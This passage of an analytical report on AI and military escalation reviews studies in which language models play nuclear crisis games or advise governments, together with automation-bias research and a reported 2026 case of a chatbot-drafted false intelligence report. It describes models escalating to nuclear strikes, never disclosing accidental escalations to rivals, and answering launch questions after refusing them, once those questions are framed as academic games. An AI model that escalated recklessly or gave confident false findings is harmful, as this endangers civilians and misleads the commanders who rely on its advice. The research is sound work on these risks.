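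Rivals also treated accidental escalations as deliberate. After one of Claude's, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". The program invited models to consider telling a rival when an escalation had been unintended, but none did. The models in Payne's games had no independent source to check, whereas officers in 1979 and 1980 could compare a false alarm with other sensors.

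### Signals, strikes and the figure of 95%

Payne's study attracted a great deal of press attention, much of it about a single figure, 95%. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that the models had "launched nuclear strikes" in that share of scenarios. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the figure for signalling. This difference suggests that journalists may have confused threats with strikes.

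Payne's paper reports that both sides sent nuclear signals in 95% of games, and that at least one side reached 450 or above in 95% of games. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* likewise reports that 20 of the 21 matches included a nuclear strike.

The figure for strikes is less certain than the one for signals, because every action at 450 or above counts as tactical use, even though 850 and 950 are only threats. A model that went straight from a conventional attack to threatening cities would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne's totals also include actions that the accident rule raised to a higher level. So a model deliberately chose a nuclear strike in at most 95% of games.

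The accident rule matters most for all-out war. Payne's results list GPT-5.2 as reaching all-out war in 14% of its games, or two games. It had chosen 950, a final warning, in one and 725, a series of nuclear strikes, in the other, but the accident rule raised both to 1,000. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. Computer Weekly repeated the 14% figure without mentioning accidents and mistakenly attributed Gemini's 79% figure for tactical use to GPT-5.2.

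*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's accidents could only make an action more severe. The 46 accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and GPT-5.2's two all-out wars ended their games before it could react to the accident. This is a fair criticism of the results for all-out war, but it does not make GPT-5.2 look cautious, since a series of nuclear strikes is already far beyond anything a government has done since 1945.

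According to the same critique, even the most aggressive model took actions at 450 or above no more than 11% of the time. This is consistent with the 95% figure, because a low rate per decision can still make such an action likely in a crisis with many decisions. The average game lasted about 16 turns, so it contained about 32 choices. If each choice independently had an 11% chance of reaching 450, about 98% of games would include at least one such action. Even at 2% per choice, nearly half would.

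### How much of this came from the rules?

Payne's game rewards escalation. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, so a side that concedes loses territory unless its rival concedes more. A model trying to win therefore has good reason never to concede. Even a game that ends in nuclear strikes has a winner, unless both sides choose all-out war in the same turn.

The scoring also removes an important part of the security dilemma. Both sides do best in the Stag Hunt if both hold back, but in Payne's game one side's gain is the other's loss, so mutual restraint leaves neither better off. Those incentives are closer to those of two greedy states than of two frightened ones. The models' lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence of what they would advise a government that preferred peace to victory.

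Some of the instructions also encourage escalation. In the scenario about a feared nuclear attack, each side reads that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". A government that believed this would strike first under any of the earlier calculations. Gemini's only deliberate all-out war came in this scenario, on turn 4. The wording alone did not determine how the models acted, however, because Claude opened the same scenario by returning its forces to their starting positions, noting that its intelligence was only moderately reliable.

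It is also hard to know how much the deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Payne used deadlines in four scenarios but not in three others, and he acknowledges that this mixes the effects of time pressure and story. In two of the scenarios with deadlines, the country or its government faces destruction, while the stakes are lower in all three without them.

The contest over minerals is better evidence that deadlines matter, because GPT-5.2 reached at least 450 in both of its games even though nobody threatened the country's survival. But the side that was behind on the last turn lost everything, which could matter as much as the deadline. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

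The median of 900 also includes the two games that the accident rule turned into all-out wars. Replacing those peaks with the levels GPT-5.2 chose lowers the median for its eight games to about 790, still far above 175.

Each model's percentages come from only 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. Even if we treat these as independent, GPT-5.2's 64% is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 87%, and Claude's 86% with one between about 57% and 98%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that all three models will cross the nuclear threshold in such a game than it is for any ranking of them.

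The models were also playing characters. Payne's instructions describe one leader as cautious and worried about looking weak, and the other as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take high risks. A model that acts recklessly in the second role may be playing it well. Payne had each model play both leaders, and the differences between models remained. This suggests the roles do not explain those differences, but the roles could still have made every model more aggressive.

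Payne's game had no human players, so nobody knows whether people would have done better under the same rules. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models, not about how human leaders behave in a crisis. They also suggest that the models escalate because of the texts they learn from. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve in much more detail than how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. The explanation is plausible, but they do not test it.

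### The same model in two other tests

Two later studies included GPT-5.2 and got very different results from Payne's and from each other's.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise governments on 151 imaginary problems, 76 of them about escalation. Two specialists in international relations wrote the problems, and the researchers then created versions with different real countries as the government. In the escalation problems, a model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Each model answered every version five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

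None of the models recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, at rates of 8 to 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of recommending no escalation (58%) but also the highest rate of recommending nuclear use (1.9%). An average level of escalation would hide this combination, including the rare nuclear recommendations that a government would care about a great deal.

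The models often gave inconsistent answers. For a typical model, all five answers to the same question about escalation agreed 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases the five included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. DeepSeek-V3.2 mixed the two in 42% of cases. Jensen and colleagues warn that a consistent model is not necessarily safe, because Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

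The models' recommendations also varied widely with the country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. An earlier study by Jensen and other colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, found that models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, but it covered the use of force in general.

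These differences could feed a spiral if planners use a model to predict a rival's actions. An American officer who asks a model what North Korea will do may get an answer focused more on nuclear weapons than if the same facts described another country. If the answer exaggerates the danger, the officer will think an attack is more likely and be more tempted to strike first.

Jensen and colleagues also tested advice on arms control, which is one way out of an arms race. Gemini recommended against cooperation in 69% of its answers, although it was the model most likely to avoid escalation in a crisis. GPT-5.2 recommended cooperation in 56%. The models could choose only between cooperating and refusing. When a small follow-up test added "None of the above", they chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. Such conditions are sensible when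 the value of restraint depends on what the rival does.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) varied the language of the question in a scenario designed to make a nuclear attack as attractive as possible. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against a country without nuclear weapons. Under the instructions, the leadership expected to win, a launch would win immediately and the rival could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. The model's side was losing badly in one version, level with its rival in another and about to win without a launch in a third. Each model answered each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

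GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100% of runs, whatever the language and even when it was already winning. Three other models launched almost as often. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. When it was winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When it was losing, the language made little difference, and it launched in 97% of runs in English and 90% in Japanese.

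Touchent then varied the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the question. Given the question in English and no instruction about reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs. Adding a single sentence that told it to write out its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%. When it had to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims because of the atomic bombings of 1945. Claude's answers in Japanese did mention moral costs more often than its answers in English. In the version of the scenario that Claude was already winning, it launched in one of the 13 English answers that used moral language and in 11 of the other 17. But Touchent had no access to the models' training texts, so the explanation is a guess. Using Japanese also doesn't reliably prevent launches. Several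 models launched almost regardless of language, and in that same version Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in French.

The three studies give three very different pictures of GPT-5.2.

| Study | What the model had to do | What a nuclear strike achieved | How often it chose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Territory, if the rival escalated less | Reached 450 or above in 64% of its games |
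| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a government | Nothing, since the test ended with the answer | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Choose the last move in a board game | Certain victory without retaliation | 93 to 100% of runs |

The first percentage counts games and the other two count answers, so they aren't directly comparable, but the differences are still too large for GPT-5.2 to have one fixed readiness to use nuclear weapons. It used them most when the rules gave it the most to gain from them. This is somewhat reassuring, because a nuclear attack on a real rival is rarely free of risk. But a planner who describes a crisis to the model as a contest that must be won may be creating the conditions in which it is most likely to choose nuclear weapons.

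### Can simple instructions reduce escalation?

If small changes in wording can make a model more aggressive, they might also make it more cautious. Elbaum and Panter tested this with a simplified version of Rivera's simulation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They ran each variation ten times.

Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. At the original temperature, telling the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57%, to 2.76, and the model stopped taking nuclear actions. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%.

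Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the escalation in earlier studies came from using the models carelessly. But they tested one small model in a scenario that began in peace, which is much easier than a crisis with a deadline. The simulated countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less than before.

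A lower temperature makes a model's answers more predictable without improving its judgment. If its most likely answer is to attack, it will give that answer more often. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so its results don't show whether the instruction to de-escalate led to good advice. A model that always looks for ways to de-escalate would give good advice against a frightened rival and possibly bad advice against a greedy one, but it would score equally well in both cases.

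### Advising a commander

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. A model advising the military works under different conditions from one playing these games. It may have access to intelligence reports and follow instructions its developers wrote for military use, and officers may be able to reject its proposals. Jensen and colleagues think such a system may behave differently from the basic model and argue that it needs its own tests. It could escalate more or less than the basic model, because military instructions might stress victory or caution. Companies also keep releasing new models, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

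The simulations are most useful as a warning about how unstable a model's advice can be. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a question, a staff officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation. If five officers ask separately, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one will see it, and that officer may mistake it for the model's usual answer. An officer who already favours a threat could also keep asking until the model recommends one. Staffs can reduce both risks by asking the same question many times and reporting all the answers.

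Refusals offer limited protection. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, would not answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the question was posed as a move in an academic game. Military staffs routinely plan with war games, so they could get such answers without trying to bypass safeguards.

None of these studies measured a model's response threshold, the probability of an attack at which its advice changes from waiting to striking. To measure it, researchers would give a model the same crisis many times and vary only the probability that an attack is under way. They would then need to give the same cases to experienced officers. If the model recommended striking at 20% and the officers waited until 60%, that would be good evidence that the model's advice was more dangerous. The existing simulations don't rule out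 the opposite result.

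## How do people act when machines advise them or fight for them?

Most military AI advises a person, who makes the decision. Its effect on a crisis therefore depends on what people do with the advice, and games between language models cannot show that.

### Trusting the screen too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite other evidence that contradicts it.

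In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how students in a simple flight simulator responded to a computer's mistakes. Every student had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer that told them when something needed attention. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the events it missed, while those with only the gauges noticed 97% of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

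Mistakes on this scale would remove most of the benefit of having an officer check a warning. In the earlier missile-warning example, the officer accepted 5% of false alarms and 80% of real ones, so about 61% of accepted alarms were real. If the officer starts to trust the screen and accepts half of the false alarms and 95% of the real ones, only about 16% of accepted alarms are real.

People can also trust machines too little. They may reject good advice because a computer gave it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

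Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and said whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. After answering, some received a suggestion from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as highly competent and others as less so.

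People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those with a little more experience relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the people who knew AI best. How difficult the task was and how the adviser was described also influenced how people used the advice.

The experiment suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave an officer worse at judging it than either no introduction or a long one. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned. People who choose to learn a lot about AI may have been more careful to begin with. The participants were also members of the public who risked nothing by misidentifying a plane, and researchers have run very few experiments of this kind with soldiers.

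### Will officers learn when to trust it?

Horowitz applies a similar idea to whole armed forces, describing a cycle from early overconfidence to a later "trust gap". The goal is calibration, where people trust a system about as much as it deserves.

This cycle begins with overconfidence, but the least experienced people in the survey were slightly distrustful of AI. These are consistent if an armed force that has just adopted AI resembles the people with a little experience rather than those with none.

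Officers become calibrated faster when they find out sooner that they were wrong. A person who adds up a restaurant bill incorrectly on a calculator will probably notice. An analyst who wrongly reports what a foreign ship is carrying may never find out, because nobody opens the containers. An officer watching for nuclear attacks may serve for years without seeing a real one.

Frequent updates make it even harder for users to learn how much to trust a model. An analyst may spend months learning which questions a model answers badly and then receive a new model with different weaknesses. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to deploy new models within 30 days of release, which could keep users near the stage at which people trust AI too much.

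Overconfidence can also outlast the hype if it changes how a military organises its work. Horowitz warns that a government that trusted its warning software completely might reduce the number of officers on watch or remove them all. If the government later found the software less reliable than it had thought, it would no longer have people with the experience to check it.

### Wargames with autonomous forces

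*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues (2020), describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation. Players acted as governments and commanders in a future confrontation in East Asia between China and a coalition of the United States and its allies. Both sides had many autonomous systems, and the players could decide how much freedom to give them.

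The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. American and allied commanders had chosen their machines' settings, but the machines responded with force in a situation that the commanders had not foreseen and wanted to calm down.

Players also signaled resolve by giving the machines more freedom, because this made their forces harder to restrain. This is close to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", and it suggests that governments might increase autonomy during a crisis even if they think it is dangerous.

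RAND's game shows how automated escalation could happen, but not how likely it is. RAND did not run the same crisis with human-operated forces, so nobody knows whether the players would have escalated less. The people running the game also had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave.

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, gave teams of national security professionals similar crises in which an adversary shot down one of their aircraft. For some teams the aircraft was a drone, and for others it had a crew. Teams that lost a drone retaliated less. They had no deaths to avenge and no crew to rescue, so they could treat the loss as damage to property.

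A real crisis in June 2019 followed this pattern. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved strikes in response but called them off. He said killing perhaps 150 people would be out of proportion, and that "we didn't have a man or woman in the drone". An Iranian general said his forces could have hit an American patrol plane with about 35 people aboard, but chose the drone instead. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States responded with protests.

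These cases support the view that replacing crewed aircraft with drones can make escalation less likely after a loss. But governments may take more risks with drones, and their opponents may be quicker to shoot at them. Suppose a country retaliates after 60% of attacks on its crewed aircraft and 20% of attacks on its drones. If switching to drones more than triples the number of attacks, the country will retaliate more often than before.

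RAND's report also suggested that uncrewed forces might deter attacks less well than crewed ones. Killing soldiers gives their government a strong reason to fight back, and an attacker who knows this may stay away. If losing a drone provokes little response, a drone guarding a border is a weaker deterrent. The milder response is an advantage against a frightened rival, but a greedy rival might treat it as permission to keep going.

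The drones in Lin-Greenberg's games had no pilots on board, but people still decided how to use them and how to respond to their loss, so his results provide little evidence about autonomy. RAND's players had given some of those decisions to machines. Together, these results suggest that removing pilots from aircraft is safer than removing people from those decisions.

### Do people escalate more when AI is involved?

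AI could also affect a crisis merely because one side knows that the other has it. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes crisis games held in early 2023 for players with at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers randomly varied how much players knew about a rival great power's use of AI.

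Players' knowledge of the rival's AI had no observable effect on their strategies. They generally combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military measures, as governments already do. CSIS was more worried about attacks on the networks that carry military data, because a country that cannot see what is happening may fear the worst or set off an automatic response.

This is mildly reassuring, but a small number of games can easily miss a moderate effect. The games also examined players' beliefs about a rival's AI, not their reliance on their own. A player who stays calm on learning that a rival uses AI might still accept bad advice from their own system.

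In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) compared people with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in the same simulated crisis. In the scenario, set in 2026, an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces block the ships that try to help it. The people played one committee of senior officials, and GPT-4, with no special training for the task, played another.

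The human players repeatedly escalated and showed that they were willing to confront China directly. GPT-4 played defensively and tried to keep the confrontation small. The National Security Institute at George Mason University, which published the report, said the model's thinking was broad and well structured, but that its reliability problems meant more games were needed before anyone used such models for policy.

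In the study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, by contrast, language models were more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the same two countries. This exercise was a single test of an old model, so it cannot show that machines are more cautious than people in general, but it does show that people are not always more cautious than machines. Caution is not always better, since GPT-4's restraint might have prevented a battle or might have encouraged Chinese forces to demand more.

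The two committees worked separately, so the exercise does not show what the people would have done with GPT-4's advice. A cautious model might have slowed them down, or they might have ignored its suggestions and used it to work out the details of a plan they already preferred.

Staff officers have also found more ordinary weaknesses in language models. Military Strategy Magazine describes experiments by the US Army War College with officers from the headquarters responsible for army operations in North America. The models they used could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember information over long periods. Such faults could lead a commander to think that forces would arrive in time when they could not, or that a rival's ships were nearer than they were. Later models have improved in some of these respects, but an officer who does not check a fluent plan can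 still miss a basic error in it.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Two well-known accidents show that trusting a machine too little and trusting it too much can both kill people.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off nearby. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly showed the plane climbing and had received a civilian identification code from it. But sailors reported an Iranian fighter descending towards the ship. The captain, who had only a few minutes to decide, fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

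Navy investigators blamed stress and the crew's tendency to interpret the data as the attack they expected. The computer may have added to the confusion, because it had changed the airliner's identifying number and then given the old one to another aircraft, which was descending. Even so, the crew would have avoided the mistake if it had believed the altitude its own system showed for the airliner. Iran did not attack American forces in response, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

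In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of Patriot air-defence batteries trusted their software too much. On 23 March the software at one battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The crew accepted this and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April another battery's software tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that the crew followed an order to ready its launchers but did not mean to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired and destroyed an American Navy jet, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the army had trained operators to trust the Patriot's software.

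A third incident came closer to escalation. On 24 March the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft, and he fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, and the two sides were allies who could quickly find out what had happened. Rival forces would have had more reason to keep shooting.

Both systems needed an independent check. The Vincennes crew could have used the display to correct their fear, while at the Patriot batteries, a person with other information about friendly aircraft could have caught the display's error.

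### The Chinese ship

The closest known case of AI advice leading towards a clash between major powers became public in September 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that the American military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

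According to CNN's account, as reported by the Israeli news site Ynetnews, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or made for the government.

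Military officials took the report seriously because it looked like the ones they normally relied on. They began preparing an interception, and aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it, and found the mistake.

| Stage | What went wrong | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | The analyst comparing its answer with the original intelligence |
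| Writing | AI gave a doubtful finding the form of a finished report | A note saying that AI had produced the finding and how sure the analyst was |
| Distribution | The report reached commanders with the error still in it | A second analyst who had not used the same chatbot |
| Preparation | Forces got ready to act on a single false report | The late review, which did catch it |

The most important failure was that nobody caught the chatbot's mistake before the report was distributed. If the analyst had asked a bad question but checked the answer, the mistake would not have reached anyone else. Chatbots are known to invent facts, so the procedure should have been able to handle a wrong answer. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how to check AI-generated information before using it in operations.

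The standard format also made the report seem better supported than it was. The report contained the same evidence as the original finding, much as the matching screens in November 1979 all showed the same test data. Readers used to careful reports may assume that someone has already checked the evidence. Automation bias could therefore affect officials who did not know that a machine was involved.

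#### How strong is the evidence?

The story relies on four sources whom CNN did not name, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four sources said the military moved towards an interception, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false", but outsiders cannot check that against the manifest.

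The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions before publication. Afterwards, a defence official gave The Daily Beast a statement, which appeared in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or planned operations and said the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The statement neither confirms nor denies the incident. The account is fairly credible because four sources agree on the main events, but they may have had their own reasons to criticise the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI, and the details could change if officials release documents.

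#### Did it almost start a war?

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) suggests that the incident could have led to human extinction.

The public evidence supports only the weaker claim that the United States seems to have come close to boarding a Chinese ship by mistake. For a war to follow, the boarding would have had to go badly, China would have had to respond with force, and the two governments would have had to let the fighting grow. Suppose the boarding had a 20% chance of causing deaths, China had a 10% chance of responding to those deaths with force, and the resulting clash had a 10% chance of becoming a war. The boarding would then have carried a 0.2% risk of war, or one in 500. These figures are guesses, and a one-in-500 risk of war between nuclear powers is alarming, but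 it is far too low to say that the two countries almost went to war.

Earlier American mistakes about China also suggest a lower risk. In 1993 American intelligence claimed that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship, and it waited at sea for about three weeks before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found no such chemicals. China was furious, but the two countries did not fight.

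In 1999 the CIA tried to find a Yugoslav arms agency on a map of Belgrade and mistakenly picked the Chinese embassy. An American bomber struck the embassy and killed three people. The databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts with Washington but did not retaliate with force.

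No chatbot caused either mistake, so false intelligence about China can arise without AI. The comparison has limits, because China's armed forces are much stronger now, and in 2026 the United States was already at war in the region. American officers watching for aid to Iran may also have found the false report easier to believe than they would have in peacetime.

AI reduced the work needed to produce a convincing error. An analyst who had to read the intercepts and write the report by hand would have had more chances to notice that the evidence did not fit. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it. One source said the episode was not an isolated case. But nobody has published how often reports prepared with AI are wrong, or how that compares with reports that people prepare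 alone. The ship incident shows that a false claim in a report prepared with AI can nearly lead to military action, but not whether this happens more often than with reports by human analysts alone.

### AI in the war with Iran

The best-documented recent use of AI to support American strikes was in the same war. Arab News reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process large amounts of data. He did not name the tools, but said they cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when.

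Cooper's statement is evidence that AI made parts of the campaign faster, though he had an interest in making the technology look good. It does not show that AI caused the war or led either government to widen it. No public evidence shows that software recommended a major step such as attacking a new kind of target or bringing in another country.

In the deadliest disputed case, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The United States has not disclosed whether AI helped select the target. Outdated records or a human mistake could also explain such a strike, as they did in Belgrade, so the deaths alone are not evidence of a software error.

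A faster pace can still influence escalation indirectly, by letting more targeting errors through. Israeli analysts used to identify roughly 50 targets a year, but with AI they have reached 100 in a single day, according to Arab News. Suppose that 5% of proposed targets are wrong and that officers catch 80% of the errors. At 100 targets a day, one wrong target gets through. If officers have to hurry and catch only 40%, three get through. A strike on any of these could kill civilians or hit something the enemy considers off limits, and so provoke a response that neither government planned.

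Speed also affects how much damage a force can do before governments talk. If it can hit as many targets in a day as it once did in a week, a pause for diplomacy on the third day comes after much more destruction. But a short campaign might end before other countries join it. The record of the Iran war is not yet good enough to show which effect was larger.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI can hide people's sense of responsibility for mistakes, which may make them more willing to use force. To test this, researchers could give officers the same target and evidence, tell half that an AI system recommended the strike and half that a human analyst did, and compare how many in each group approve it. In the war itself, the same commanders had AI throughout, so no comparable group fought without it.

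## What could make escalation less likely?

A government can try to make escalation less likely by making its defensive forces easier to tell from offensive ones, reducing the advantage of striking first, giving leaders more time to decide, or cutting the number of errors that reach them. Most proposals for military AI would affect only one or two of these factors.

### Signals that a greedy state would not send

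Glaser's point about buying only defensive weapons applies to any signal of peaceful intent. A rival will believe the signal if a greedy state would have been unwilling to send it. Kydd and other political scientists call this a costly signal. In December 1988, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. An invasion of West Germany would have required both, and NATO could observe the withdrawal.

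Suppose a government sees a 40% chance that its rival is peaceful, and expects only a peaceful rival to hold back. With the first Stag Hunt payoffs, it needs that chance to be above 50% before it will hold back itself, so it arms. If the rival then makes a sacrifice that 90% of peaceful states would make but only 30% of greedy ones would, the government's estimate rises to about 67%, and it can hold back too.

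A peaceful state that fears invasion won't send away the tanks it needs to stop one, so it can best signal peaceful intent by giving up forces useful mainly for attack, such as river-crossing units.

It is hard to find a signal like this for software. A government can promise that its drones will never choose their own targets, but an update could reverse that overnight, so a greedy state gives up almost nothing by making the promise. A greedy state can also promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches, and keep that promise, because a leader who plans a deliberate attack is happy for officers to carry it out. This promise may prevent accidents, but a rival can learn little from it about the state's motives.

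Signals that involve hardware are more believable. A state could buy interceptor drones with too little range to cross the border, or store its warheads away from its missiles, as China did for many years. Putting the warheads on the missiles takes time and a satellite might detect it, which makes a surprise attack harder. Separate storage is less of a disadvantage for a state that only wants to retaliate, as long as its warheads would survive the first attack.

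### Promises to keep people in control

France, Britain and the United States promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. According to Horowitz, all four governments have said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions.

The 2022 paper covers the actions that inform and carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons, while Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision itself. A president could keep the Biden-Xi promise and still rely entirely on software to detect an attack, which is the stage where the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 arose.

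Neither text is legally binding or provides any way to check compliance. None of the four governments had publicly withdrawn its promise by December 2026. Russia has made no such pledge, but India has endorsed the same principle. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told a UN disarmament debate in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

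A person who approves whatever the screen recommends would satisfy the wording of these promises. To be a real check, an officer needs enough time, some information that doesn't come from the same software, and permission to refuse. A government could test this in drills by mixing false alarms with realistic attacks and recording how many of each its officers reject. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. The drills would need separate equipment, since test data in the live system caused the false alarm of November 1979.

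Mexico proposed a United Nations resolution on the same subject. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, all the nuclear weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained.

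France, Britain and the United States therefore voted against a text that resembles their own 2022 promise. The public record only partly explains why. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American objection to "creating a global governance regime" with central control over the technology, but the objection concerned a second resolution, on military AI in general. The United States opposed that resolution in 2025 after supporting a similar one in 2024. Klare thinks the same outlook explains its vote on nuclear command. The wording of the nuclear command resolution may also have mattered, because it demands human control over whole communications systems, and a government might want AI to route messages through them while leaving every launch decision to people. The votes are poor evidence that any of the nine plans to automate a launch.

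Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the talks that followed have been modest. The resolution on military AI led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. In December 2026, at the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 countries called for full human control over those weapons. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

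The United States took a different approach with its February 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it agree that they should test military AI rigorously, have senior officials oversee the most dangerous uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version included human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments endorsed later that year left it out. Horowitz put the number of endorsing countries at sixty in spring 2026. Neither China nor Russia was on the American list in late 2024, so the endorsing countries were mostly ones that had little reason to fear each other's AI. The declaration could still reduce errors if it leads those countries to test more carefully, but nobody has shown that it does.

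### Rules for dangerous encounters

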